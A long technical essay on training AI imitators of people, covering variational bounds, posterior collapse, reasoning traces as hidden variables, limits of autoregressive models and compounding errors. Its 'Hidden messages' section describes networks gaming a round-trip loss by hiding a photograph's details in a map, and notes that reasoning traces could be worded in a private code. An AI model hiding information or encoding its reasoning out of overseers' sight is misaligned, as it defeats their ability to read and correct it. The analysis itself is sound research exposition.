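Burda and colleagues argue that the ordinary bound is too strict. An encoder that finds a good explanation in only 20% of its guesses may be usable, but the ordinary bound penalises it heavily for the other 80%. In their experiments, averaging over several guesses produced models that made fuller use of their hidden variables and had higher likelihoods on test data. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) shows that the method is equivalent to using the ordinary bound with a more flexible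 encoder.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of guesses. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) notes that more guesses also make the encoder's training signal noisier, which can make learning worse overall. A trainer could avoid this by using few guesses in training and many when estimating the likelihood of the finished imitator.

### Plans that are easy to guess

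An imitator can raise its bound by making the person's response more likely or by making its own plans easier for the encoder to guess. Suppose the encoder is so simple that it can only assign 50% to each plan. The imitator described above then scores −1.697 on the diary reply. An imitator that gave this reply 19% of the time, equally often from each plan, would score higher, at −1.661, even though its frequency is slightly wrong. A third imitator that gave the reply 20% of the time, also with an equal split, would score higher than either. The objective therefore favors a less accurate imitator only when the imitator cannot have both the right frequency and plans that the encoder can guess well.

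Real encoders have restrictions of this kind. Burda and colleagues note that encoders usually treat the parts of a plan as roughly independent once the response is known. Suppose a person writes a curt reply when angry or in a hurry, but is seldom both. Given a curt reply, learning that the person was in a hurry makes anger less likely, but such an encoder can't represent that connection. Training therefore discourages the imitator from using anger and hurry as separate parts of its plan.

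*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that the gap often comes more from imperfect encoder networks than from such restrictions. One reason is that training adapts the generator to the restrictions, the effect Burda and colleagues describe.

An imitator may learn plans that differ from the person's own. The record contains only responses, so any set of plans that produces the right responses has the same likelihood, and the bound is higher for plans that the encoder can infer. This is harmless if we only want matching responses, but it matters a great deal if we want to use the imitator's plans as evidence of what the person was thinking.

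### Plans that go unused

The bound can also be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}\big[\log q(y\mid a)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(r(a\mid y)\,\|\,q(a)\big)$$

The first term rewards plans that make the person's response likely. The second penalizes the information that the encoder puts into the plan, measured by how much the encoder's distribution over plans differs from the one the imitator normally draws from.

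A strong text model can predict each word of a letter well from the earlier words alone. If it reaches the same likelihood without a plan as with one, it scores higher on the objective by ignoring the plan. It then has no plan to guess, so the gap between the lower bound and the likelihood is zero, while a model that uses a plan will have some gap. This is called posterior collapse, because the posterior over plans becomes the same for every response. In the text models discussed in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018), the result is an ordinary language model.

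*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes how training can get stuck in this state and gives two remedies. At first the imitator cannot make much use of a plan, so the quickest way to raise the bound is to stop putting information into the plan. The imitator then never learns to use one. The first remedy starts the penalty on information at zero and slowly raises it to its full value. The second, called free bits, exempts the first λ nats of information in each group of hidden variables from the penalty. In an earlier experiment, free bits worked well for values of λ from 0.125 to 2.

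*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) distinguishes two conditions that can occur at different times during training. In one, the encoder returns the same guess for every response, and in the other, the imitator's response no longer depends on its plan. The bound may not be the only cause of either, because *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) cites a finding that training on the exact likelihood can also get stuck with an unused plan.

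Posterior collapse does not by itself make an imitator less faithful. A collapsed text model has the strengths and weaknesses of any next-token predictor. But its developers cannot steer it, because changing the plan no longer changes the response.

### Plans that training never visits

Kingma and Welling note that variational training penalises a model only slightly for adding behaviour that humans don't show, because the shortfall includes the forward KL. Hidden variables make it easier for the model to add such behaviour.

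During training, the imitator learns to respond only from plans that the encoder infers from the person's responses. In use, it chooses plans on its own. Suppose that, across all the person's responses, the encoder never infers certain plans that the imitator chooses 5% of the time, and infers the rest in the right proportions. The bound's penalty for this mismatch is −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats. In use, 5% of the imitator's responses will come from plans it never trained on, and those responses may be unlike anything the person does. Imitator B's alien act had the same frequency and the same penalty.

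Training will discourage unused plans if the imitator can adjust how often it chooses each one, but many variational autoencoders fix these probabilities in advance. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar danger in language models that write out their reasoning. The KL term keeps the encoder's guesses away from reasoning that the model would be unlikely to produce, but it does not ensure that they cover all the reasoning the model is likely to produce.

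### Blurred pictures and diffusion models

The blur typical of variational image generators comes largely from how they model noise. The generator usually outputs an average brightness for each pixel and treats the real image as that average plus Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ. Raising the bound then means lowering the squared error divided by 2σ². *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that the best output for a given plan is the average of all the images that could have led to that plan. If a pixel is black in half of those images and white in the rest, the generator outputs grey.

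The size of σ determines how much detail is lost. If two equally common images share a plan, the generator outputs their average. Each image is then *d*/2 from the output, where *d* is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two images' pixels, and this error adds *d*²/(8σ²) nats to the loss. Giving the images separate plans removes this error but adds log 2 nats of information to the loss. Separate plans therefore reduce the loss only if *d* is more than about 2.4σ, so the generator blurs smaller differences.

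Text models of this kind don't have the same problem, because they output a probability for each word. When the record is evenly split between "left" and "right", they give each word a probability of 50% and don't have to output something in between.

Diffusion models avoid most of the blur by generating an image in many small steps. *Generative Models* (2026) treats them as an extension of variational autoencoders. The encoder is a fixed procedure that repeatedly shrinks a real image's pixel values a little and adds a little noise, until only noise is left. The hidden variables are the noisy copies, and the generator learns to reverse one step at a time. Its training loss is a sum of squared errors, one for each step, derived from the same kind of lower bound on likelihood. Fixing the encoder makes training more stable than in models that stack several layers of learned hidden variables.

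Since roughly 2023, roboticists have also used diffusion models to imitate human demonstrations, with a short series of movements taking the place of the image. The driver who passes an obstacle on either side shows why this suits imitation. Suppose the driver steers at exactly −1 or +1, equally often. The generator still estimates an average, but the average depends on the noisy value it has reached:

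- When the noisy copy contains 10% of the original signal, a value of 0.5 says little about the side, and the best estimate of the steering is 0.05.
- When it contains 90% of the signal, the same value of 0.5 makes the best estimate 0.98.

By the last steps, the generator has settled on one side, so it avoids the single Gaussian's error of steering at the obstacle.

### Hidden messages, and Christiano's question

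Variational training penalises hidden messages in responses for the same reason that ordinary likelihood training does, and a bad encoder can only lower the bound. But the trainer has to average over many guesses, because a single guess can give a ratio above the true probability, such as the ratio of 1.4 in the diary example.

An encoder could also copy the person's response into the plan, so that the imitator would only have to repeat it. This raises the first term of the bound, but the second term penalizes the plan according to how unlikely the imitator would have been to write it without seeing the response. The round-trip loss in CycleGAN had no such penalty, so the networks could lower it by hiding a photograph's details in a map.

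This protection does not cover the plan's wording. No record shows how a plan should be worded, so a plan written in a private code can score as well as one in plain English.

When Taylor made the proposal, Christiano asked whether there are human behaviours that an imitator could produce but could not learn to imitate in this way, and whether the method might cause problems like hidden messages. Pareek and Risteski's *The Effects of Invertibility on the Representational Complexity of Encoders* (2021) gives part of an answer. If a generator is "strongly invertible", its encoder need not be much more complex than the generator. For some other generators, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, an accurate encoder has to be exponentially larger. Such a generator could match the person perfectly and still have a poor bound. This limit is behind the agenda's warning about "reversible"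 algorithms.

### Reasoning traces as hidden variables

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Records of people usually contain the answers without the thinking behind them, so the reasoning trace is a natural hidden variable. One training method has the model write a trace *a* for a situation *x*, then rewards it with the log-probability that it gives to the recorded answer *y*. Training makes the better traces more likely and also trains the model directly to give the recorded answer after each trace. The average reward is a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

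$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q(a\mid x)}\big[\log q(y\mid a,x)\big]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q(a\mid x)}\big[q(y\mid a,x)\big]=\log q(y\mid x)$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, since an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The resulting bound is also the evidence lower bound for an encoder that uses the model's own distribution over traces, without conditioning on the answer. For the diary reply, the bound would be −1.801.

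The reward penalizes traces that make a random choice on the person's behalf. Suppose an imitator is trained on the person who answers directly 70% of the time, asks a question 25% of the time and refuses 5% of the time. It picks one of these actions in its trace at the person's own rates, then follows the trace 98% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 1% of the time. Its overall frequencies almost match the person's, and its true loss is 0.747 nats against a minimum of 0.746. But the choice in the trace often differs from what the person did on that occasion, so the average loss under this reward is 2.06 nats. An imitator with the right frequencies and no choice in its trace would have an average loss of only 0.746 nats. Traces can still help with work that has a definite result, such as a calculation.

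JEPO, a 2025 method from Tang and colleagues, averages the probability over several traces and then takes the logarithm, as Burda and colleagues do with several guesses. With four traces, the loss in the example falls from 2.06 to 1.07 nats.

Another solution is to use a real encoder. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), the encoder receives a hint about the answer when it writes the trace, so it produces reasoning that is more likely to lead to that answer. Wen and colleagues use one language model in both roles. For some training examples it receives only the question, and for others it receives the answer before writing the reasoning. They include both kinds of trace to avoid the untrained reasoning they warn about. Their method improved performance on reasoning tests by 12.4% over the starting model and 2.3% over the best comparable method. *ReGuLaR* (2026) replaces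 the written trace with a sequence of internal states and trains them with a lower bound.

### Rewards compared in February 2026

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards on two language models with 3 billion parameters each. Two of its four data sets contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check, and the other two contain mostly long answers.

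One alternative is to reward the probability of the recorded answer instead of its logarithm. On average, this is the same as giving the model a reward of 1 when it reproduces the answer exactly and 0 otherwise. This is a poor objective for imitating someone whose answers vary. For the person who answers directly 70% of the time, a perfect imitator would score 0.555 on average, while a model that always answered directly would score 0.70. The average logarithm is highest when the model's frequencies match the person's.

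The table gives results for one of the two models, Llama 3.2, on MATH, a set of short-answer problems, and on long mathematical proofs. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training | MATH: correct, most likely answer | MATH: correct, sampled answer | MATH: perplexity | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
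| Reward for correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised, no trace | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, the log-probability reward gave by far the best perplexity of the three rewards, and about the same success rate as the other two when the model chose its most likely tokens. It had a lower success rate than the others when the model sampled its answers, because it leaves some probability on plausible alternatives. The sampled results matter more for imitation, because an imitator has to sample to reproduce a person's variety.

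On long proofs, the model learned almost nothing from the probability reward, because the chance of reproducing a whole proof exactly is tiny. The log-probability reward did as well as ordinary supervised training, but only by almost eliminating the reasoning. The traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, about 5 of which were formatting. The model had stopped using its hidden variable, much as in posterior collapse.

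Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain why the traces shrink. They found that, before training, shorter traces tended to go with higher log-probabilities for the recorded answer, which would push the model to write shorter traces. The penalty for making random choices in the trace seems unlikely to be the main cause, because JEPO reduces that penalty and its traces on proofs still shrank to 34 tokens. Penalising short traces kept the traces long but made the predictions worse. First training the model to answer after a trace kept the length at around 100 to 200 tokens, but the results were no better than with supervised training.

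Tang and colleagues beat supervised training on long answers with JEPO only after training about ten times as long. People's letters and conversations are also long and have no single correct answer, so a model that imitates them may need a similar amount of computation before its traces are useful. Gandhi and colleagues have tested likelihood rewards on real conversations.

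## What the imitator must be able to compute under each objective

A language model that first writes a plan in a reasoning trace can make decisions before it writes the words that depend on them. How much this helps depends on the training objective, because the objectives require different abilities. Adversarial training only requires the imitator to produce responses. Next-token likelihood also requires it to compute the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Variational training requires probabilities for the plan and for the response given the plan, as well as an encoder that infers the plan from a finished response.

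Suppose a person picks two 300-digit prime numbers at random, multiplies them, and writes down the product *N* followed by the two primes, smaller one first. A computer makes this easy, because about one in 690 numbers of that size is prime and primality tests are fast. Recovering the primes from *N* is called factoring, and nobody knows a practical way to do it for numbers this large. The table shows what the imitator must compute under each objective if the person writes the same numbers in a different order or leaves some out.

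| The person writes | Next-token likelihood | Variational, with the primes as the plan | Adversarial, with hidden random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The primes, then *N* | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| *N*, then the primes | Imitator must factor | Easy | Easy |
| Only *N* | Up to 14 nats lost without factoring | Encoder must factor | Easy to write, hard to check |

### Writing the product first

*N* determines both primes, so a perfect imitator that has just written *N* would be certain of every digit that follows. An imitator that can only guess the digits of the smaller prime loses log 10, or 2.3 nats, on each digit, about 690 nats in total. It can then find the larger prime by division. A trainer would easily notice this loss, but more training would not remove it. When used, the imitator would almost always write a number followed by false factors, which the person never does.

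The example comes from Gabriel Wu's blog post *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* (2023). An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. In the proof, Wu gives the imitator someone else's *N* as if it had just written that number itself. A faithful imitator would continue with the factors, so a fast and faithful imitator would also be a fast factoring program.

Wu shows that an imitator gains little by writing only products that it knows how to factor. If it can factor a randomly chosen product with probability ε, its distribution overlaps with the person's by less than √ε. With a one-in-a-million chance of factoring, the overlap is below 0.1%.

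Programs that only have to sample each token, without stating probabilities, also have to factor (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026, *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*). An adversarially trained language model therefore has the same problem if the text is its only memory. The original adversarial generator avoids it by turning random noise into a whole response at once, so it can hold the primes in memory while it writes *N*.

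Arnon and colleagues also show that a program that carries *k* hidden bits from one token to the next can be closely approximated by one with no hidden memory that is about 2<sup>*k*</sup> times larger. For ten bits, the replacement is about 1,000 times larger. A 300-digit prime takes about 1,000 bits, and a program 2<sup>1000</sup> times larger would be impractically large. A model that can insert tokens anywhere can more easily write the primes first and then insert *N* in front of them.

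Ordinary writing can have the same structure. Wu's examples include a mystery novelist, who chooses the culprit before planting the clues, and a player of Twenty Questions, who chooses an object before answering. A next-token predictor has to account for every culprit or object that fits the text so far, and the difficulty depends on how many there are. Remembering which of ten suspects is guilty takes only 3.3 bits, so by Arnon and colleagues' estimate, a predictor roughly ten times the size could do without that memory. A person's private plan for a long negotiation might contain far more information.

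### Producing a response without knowing its probability

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two ways to represent a distribution. A generator turns random bits into responses with the right frequencies, and an evaluator takes a response and returns its probability.

In Kearns and colleagues' main example, hidden fair coins determine a string of visible bits. Each bit is connected to at most *k* coins and is 1 if any of them lands heads, and different bits may share coins. Anyone can toss the coins and write down the string, but calculating the probability of a given string requires counting all the coin results that could have produced it. They prove that, for *k* of 3 or more, this is as hard as counting the solutions of certain logical formulas, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

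A program can nevertheless learn to generate the strings perfectly. A bit connected to two coins is 0 a quarter of the time. Two such bits are both 0 an eighth of the time if they share one coin, and a sixteenth of the time if they share none. From frequencies like these, the program works out which bits share coins and, for small *k*, reconstructs all the connections. The result assumes that the strings come from coins connected in this way. The program also uses an algorithm designed for this task, so the result does not show that adversarial training would find the connections.

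Another example uses a number *N* that is the product of two primes. The source tosses a biased coin and hides the result in another number. For heads, this is the remainder when some square is divided by *N*, and for tails it is a number that no square leaves as a remainder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the primes can reliably tell the two kinds of number apart. An imitator can pick one of the recorded numbers at random, multiply it by a fresh random square and take the remainder after dividing by *N*. This turns heads into new heads and tails into new tails. With enough records, the imitator closely reproduces the coin's bias without being able to measure it. Under the same assumption, no efficient learner can produce a good evaluator.

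Conversely, Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes distributions for which a program can learn to calculate probabilities but cannot feasibly learn to generate samples.

An imitator may be unable to learn a distribution from examples even when a small program could both generate samples from it and compute their probabilities. Kearns and colleagues construct such distributions by assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Each sample is a random string followed by a scrambled version of it, and no efficient learner can discover the scrambling rule well enough to learn either ability. Changing the training objective would not help, because the theorem covers every efficient learning method.

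### Easy to check, hard to continue

A model that can evaluate whole texts may be unable to predict the next token. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech et al., 2021) considers texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. Checking such a text is quick, but to predict the first value after the formula, a model must determine whether any solution starts with a given value. A simple addition to the formula makes this equivalent to determining whether the original formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

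Lin and colleagues assume that solving such problems takes programs whose size grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's length, even if the programs can use stored information that took unlimited time to prepare. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. If it holds, no autoregressive model whose size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of that length can match these texts, however much data and computation go into its training. For some distributions, such a model cannot even get all the nonzero next-token probabilities right to within a constant factor.

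They compare four kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Reasonable size | Quick to score a text | Quick to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes, up to an unknown constant | No |
| Autoregressive with hidden variables | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

Autoregressive models have all three advantages, but they cannot represent some distributions that the others can.

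The theorem does not cover the factoring example, because factoring is not known to be NP-complete. It also shows only that some distributions are out of reach, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most are. In experiments, they multiplied an autoregressive model's probability for a text by a learned correction, which makes sampling slower. This only slightly improved predictions on encyclopedia articles, reviews and news. The small gain is weak evidence that such limits matter little for ordinary prose, since a better correction might have improved predictions more.

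### Working backwards from the response

A model can predict every token correctly and still be unable to infer hidden steps. A model that writes primes and then their product *N* can easily compute each next-token probability. But to write a text that ends in a particular *N*, it would have to factor *N*. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that next-token probabilities can be easy to compute while conditioning on a property of the whole text is hard.

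Variational training avoids the problem when the person writes *N* and then the two primes. The imitator chooses the primes as its plan before writing anything, and during training the encoder copies them from the end of the response. Taylor and colleagues asked whether adding information could make an irreversible task reversible, and the written primes do so here.

If the person writes only *N*, the encoder has to factor it. An imitator that multiplies two random primes is still perfect, but the trainer cannot confirm this if the encoder cannot factor *N*. Any pair of primes other than the factors of *N* has zero probability of producing *N*, so the lower bound is minus infinity.

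Training would instead favour an imitator that ignores its plan and writes a number of up to 600 digits, chosen uniformly at random. About one such number in 1.2 million is a product of two 300-digit primes, so this imitator scores only 14 nats (log 1,200,000) worse than a perfect one. Nearly all the numbers it writes are ones the person would never write. Next-token training can reach the same score without factoring.

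A discriminator that tried every divisor up to a million would reject about 96% of these numbers. But nobody knows a quick way to tell a product of two large primes from a product of three. An adversarial imitator that multiplied three 200-digit primes could therefore pass, although it would never produce a number that the person could have written. If the person also writes the factors, the discriminator can easily detect this error by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime.

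Taylor and colleagues thought that adversarial imitators could in principle use any algorithm. They cited *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) for their warning about variational training and reversible algorithms. That paper studies how to run a random process backwards, for example to infer the illumination and the reflectance of a surface from the light that reaches a camera. The method runs the process forwards many times and records each run's inputs and outputs. From these records it learns to sample plausible causes for a new observation, one step at a time.

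Stuhlmüller and colleagues prove three theorems about this:

- Samples from running the process forwards are enough to learn the correct backward steps, given an unlimited number of them.
- Samples of the causes behind one observation also help with other observations, as long as they cover the relevant cases.
- A sampler that proposes causes using the learned steps, and accepts or rejects them by a standard rule, approaches exact inference as the training samples increase.

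All three describe what happens in the limit, and none gives the number of samples required. A record of a billion multiplications would almost certainly not include the *N* that the encoder has to factor. In their experiments, a standard way of collecting training samples stopped working when steps in the process became almost deterministic, and multiplication is completely deterministic. They got around this by first training on versions of the process with less deterministic steps.

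Pareek and Risteski's result that some generators need exponentially larger encoders supports the agenda's claim better than the theorems do, since the theorems do not show that irreversible algorithms must fail. The restriction applies only during training, because the finished imitator doesn't need its encoder.

### How far written reasoning helps

Wu's simplest remedy is to let the model write tokens that are hidden from the reader. The model could choose the primes there, then write *N* and the primes in the visible response. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text of reasonable length greatly enlarges the range of texts that an autoregressive model can be built to produce. With it, a model can produce exactly the texts in any set in which every text has a short proof that it belongs. Their theorem covers which texts a model can produce, but not how often it produces each one. Hidden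 text helps only if it comes before the visible response.

Letting the model reason after it sees *N* and before it writes the primes is much less useful. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model with a limited context can carry out any computation if its output is fed back as input. Such a model could eventually factor *N*, but it would face the same limits on speed as any other program.

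The trainer must also identify which reasoning to reward. When the primes appear in the response, an encoder can copy them into the trace. Without an encoder, the model's chance of picking the person's two primes is about one in 10<sup>594</sup>, so it would never receive a useful reward. A developer could tell the model to choose two primes first, but then the developer would have supplied the method. Written reasoning therefore expands what an imitator can produce more than it expands what likelihood can teach it.

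A model can fail in practice at tasks well within these limits. *Towards Formalizing Skepticism of Autoregressive Language Models* separates limits in principle from those observed in particular models. Choosing a random six-digit number is trivial for an autoregressive model in principle, but when Wu asked GPT-4 for one 16 times in 2023, 11 of the answers began with 5, and six of those began with 523.

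### A person more able than the imitator

The person may also have a skill that the imitator lacks. In another version of Christiano's block-stacking example, the person's tower falls only 1% of the time. The imitator's tower always falls unless the imitator works slowly, which the person never does.

Compare an imitator that works quickly and fails every time with one that works slowly 99% of the time and otherwise fails at full speed:

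| | Fails every time | Slow 99%, fails 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 4.61 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.665 | 0.686 |

The forward KL is infinite for both imitators because neither ever builds a tower quickly. If each had the same tiny chance of doing so, the imitator that otherwise always fails would have a forward KL 0.046 nats lower. All three divergences therefore favour the useless imitator, though forward KL only slightly.

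Likelihood training may not penalize the failures. If the record consists of hand movements, an imitator can predict every movement perfectly and still knock over every tower because its hands are less steady. Adding a hidden plan, such as "work quickly", does not solve this, because the imitator would learn to choose the person's plan and then fail to carry it out.

With adversarial training, the result depends on the discriminator's input. If the input is a recording of the whole attempt, the discriminator can always identify slow work as the machine's, whereas a fall could be the person's, because the person occasionally has one too. If the input is only a photograph of the result, the discriminator can't distinguish the slow imitator from the person, because each one's tower stands in 99% of the photographs and has fallen in 1%. Someone who cares about the tower and not the speed would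 therefore get a more useful robot by giving the discriminator only the photograph.

### Meeting halfway

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes changing the game between imitator and evaluator so that the person tries to be mistaken for the imitator while still completing the task. In the block-stacking example, the person would slow down, and the imitator could then copy a successful method.

The procedure works if the person and the imitator can each do the task in ways the evaluator cannot tell apart. The essay calls what they share the intersection of their abilities, and it may be much smaller than the abilities of either one. If the person can only walk and the imitator can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common. When the procedure fails, the evaluator has found a rule that divides successful methods into two groups, the person's and the imitator's, and neither can learn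 a method from the other's group.

A companion essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives an example from a video game. The person sometimes collects a star that the imitator cannot learn to reach, so the evaluator learns to treat collecting a star as a sign of a human. An imitator trained against this evaluator may keep trying to collect stars and score few points, even if it could otherwise score as well as the person. Under the proposal, the person finds out what the evaluator has learned and stops collecting stars, and the evaluator then trains again. The person may be able to read the rule from a simple evaluator's weights, but might need explanations from the evaluator or help from other AI systems if the evaluator is complex. The essay suggests that researchers already do something similar informally, by concentrating on tasks and methods that their systems can copy.

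The person in the prime example could make *N* easier for a next-token imitator to produce by writing the primes first. This would not help if the task were to write only *N*, because the evaluator must be able to recognise success, and it cannot tell a product of two large primes from a product of three.

If the person adapts to the imitator, this also changes what the imitator is faithful to, because the person is now partly imitating a machine. That is acceptable to someone who wants a tower built, but a company that wants simulated customers would lose some of the behaviour it meant to study, because real customers will not slow down or avoid the stars.

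## Imitators that act on their own earlier outputs

An imitator can respond correctly in every recorded situation and still go wrong in use, because each response helps to create the next situation. If it makes an error on 0.1% of its steps, and the errors are independent, about 63% of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). The first error can put the imitator in a situation the person never faced, so the recordings may contain no examples of how to recover. For example, recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane contain no examples of steering back from the edge.

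*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the use of this calculation against language models to Yann LeCun in 2023, and points out that it is accurate only if errors are independent. One error may make the next more likely, or the imitator may recover from it.

### How errors compound

The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for an imitator with a 0.1% chance of a new error at each step.

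| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers from each error at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| Never recovers from its first error | 4.9 | 368 |

Without recovery, a run ten times as long contains about 75 times as many wrong steps, because it offers more chances of a first error and leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such compounding grows at most with the square of the run's length. Let ε be the imitator's error rate in the situations that the person's own behaviour leads to, *T* the number of steps, and *J* the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

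$$J(\text{imitator})\;\le\;J(\text{person})+T^2\varepsilon$$

At an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing. The cost grows this fast for some tasks.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

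1. The person performs the task, and the trainer fits an imitator to the record.
2. The imitator performs the task, and the person labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken.
3. The trainer adds these labels to the record, trains a new imitator on all of it, and returns to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If the person can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows only in proportion to *T*. With *u* = 5 and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is about 5 over 1,000 steps. If a single error can ruin the rest of the run, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with *T*². The error rate is now measured in the situations that the imitators reach during training, so the guarantee is useful only if some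 available imitator can learn the right action in all of them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a person's steering in a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. Imitators that learned only from the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the imitator stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The benefit was smaller in reading handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous guess as a clue, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of the information came from the image of the letter, which an earlier mistake could not change.

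Using DAgger to train an imitator of someone's letters would require that person to continue thousands of drafts that the imitator had begun. Developers of language models can avoid this when the model to be copied is another network, because that network can label any text on request. This method is called on-policy distillation.

### When longer runs do not make imitation harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without corrections if it uses the logarithmic loss of maximum likelihood. They analyse whole runs, whereas the older analysis starts from an error rate per step.

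Suppose the person always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the imitator first departs from what the person would do, its run is one that the person could have produced. The chance of at least one departure is therefore the same whether the person or the imitator is driving. The person's record is enough to estimate that chance, even though it shows nothing of what happens after a departure. If the score for a whole run lies between 0 and *R*, a departure can cost at most *R*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of score is at most

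$$8R\,\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of recorded runs and *N* the number of candidate imitators. With 10,000 runs, a million candidates and 99% confidence, the loss is at most 1.5% of *R*, however long the runs are.

This is consistent with the 37% calculation, which holds the error rate per step constant. Longer records also make errors easier to detect. A candidate that gives each of the person's actions a probability of 99.9% loses one nat of log-likelihood over 1,000 steps and 10,000 nats over 10,000 such runs, so training will find a better candidate if one exists.

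When every step can earn up to one point, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows in proportion to length, as it does with DAgger. Foster and colleagues prove that no method using corrections can do better in general under their assumptions. One assumption is that the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of *N* grows with *T*, and corrections can help.

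The guarantee is weaker because people do not always respond in the same way. The loss may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many runs. If each step earns points separately, the number of runs needed can also grow with the square of the run length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Corrections do not remove this difficulty.

An intermediate result in the proof is more useful for someone who cares about fidelity rather than a score. It covers people whose behavior varies, and it bounds the difference between the person and the imitator in the probability of *any* event over a whole run. In the example above, with the same 10,000 runs, that difference is at most 6.1 percentage points, however long each run is.

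Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators to copy neural networks with the same architecture. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but they did when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex network.

All these guarantees assume that one candidate matches the person exactly. That is very unlikely for the racing imitator, which calculated its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. So DAgger's success there does not contradict the theory.

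Corrections can also make up for behaviour that is hard to copy. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the person's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the move that corrects a wrong first move is simple. DAgger can achieve a perfect score by learning only the correction, but it would imitate the person poorly because its first moves would not resemble the person's.

### When no candidate matches the person

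Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens under misspecification. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole runs,

$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\Big)^2$$

which ranges from 0 to 2. They then ask how many times larger this distance is for the trained imitator than for the best candidate available, given plenty of data. Call this factor *C*.

In principle, *C* can stay constant however long the runs are. The ρ-estimator achieves this by comparing pairs of candidates, using the probabilities they assign to each complete recorded run, and limiting how much any single run can count. But searching over pairs of large neural networks this way is impractical.

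Ordinary maximum likelihood does worse because it puts no such limit on a single run. Suppose there are only two candidates:

- One reproduces the person exactly on 99.8% of 1,000-step runs. On the other 0.2%, it gives each action a hundredth of the probability that the person does. Its forward KL is about 0.002 × 1,000 × log 100, or 9.2 nats.
- The other is the earlier mixture that produces noise 99% of the time and imitates the person perfectly otherwise. Its forward KL is at most 4.6 nats.

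Maximum likelihood selects the noise. More generally, *C* can grow in proportion to the run length times log *W*, where *W* is the largest factor by which a candidate underestimates the probability of a single action. *C* is therefore unbounded if *W* is unbounded.

Changing the loss does not solve the problem if the new loss is still a sum over tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any such loss, *C* must grow at least in proportion to length in the worst case. Their proof uses separate parameters for each step and a best candidate whose distance from the person is only 2<sup>−*T*</sup>, so it does not show how severe the problem is for a typical language model. For the logarithmic loss, they also give an example with a less extreme mismatch, in which the squared distance grows in proportion to length until it is large.

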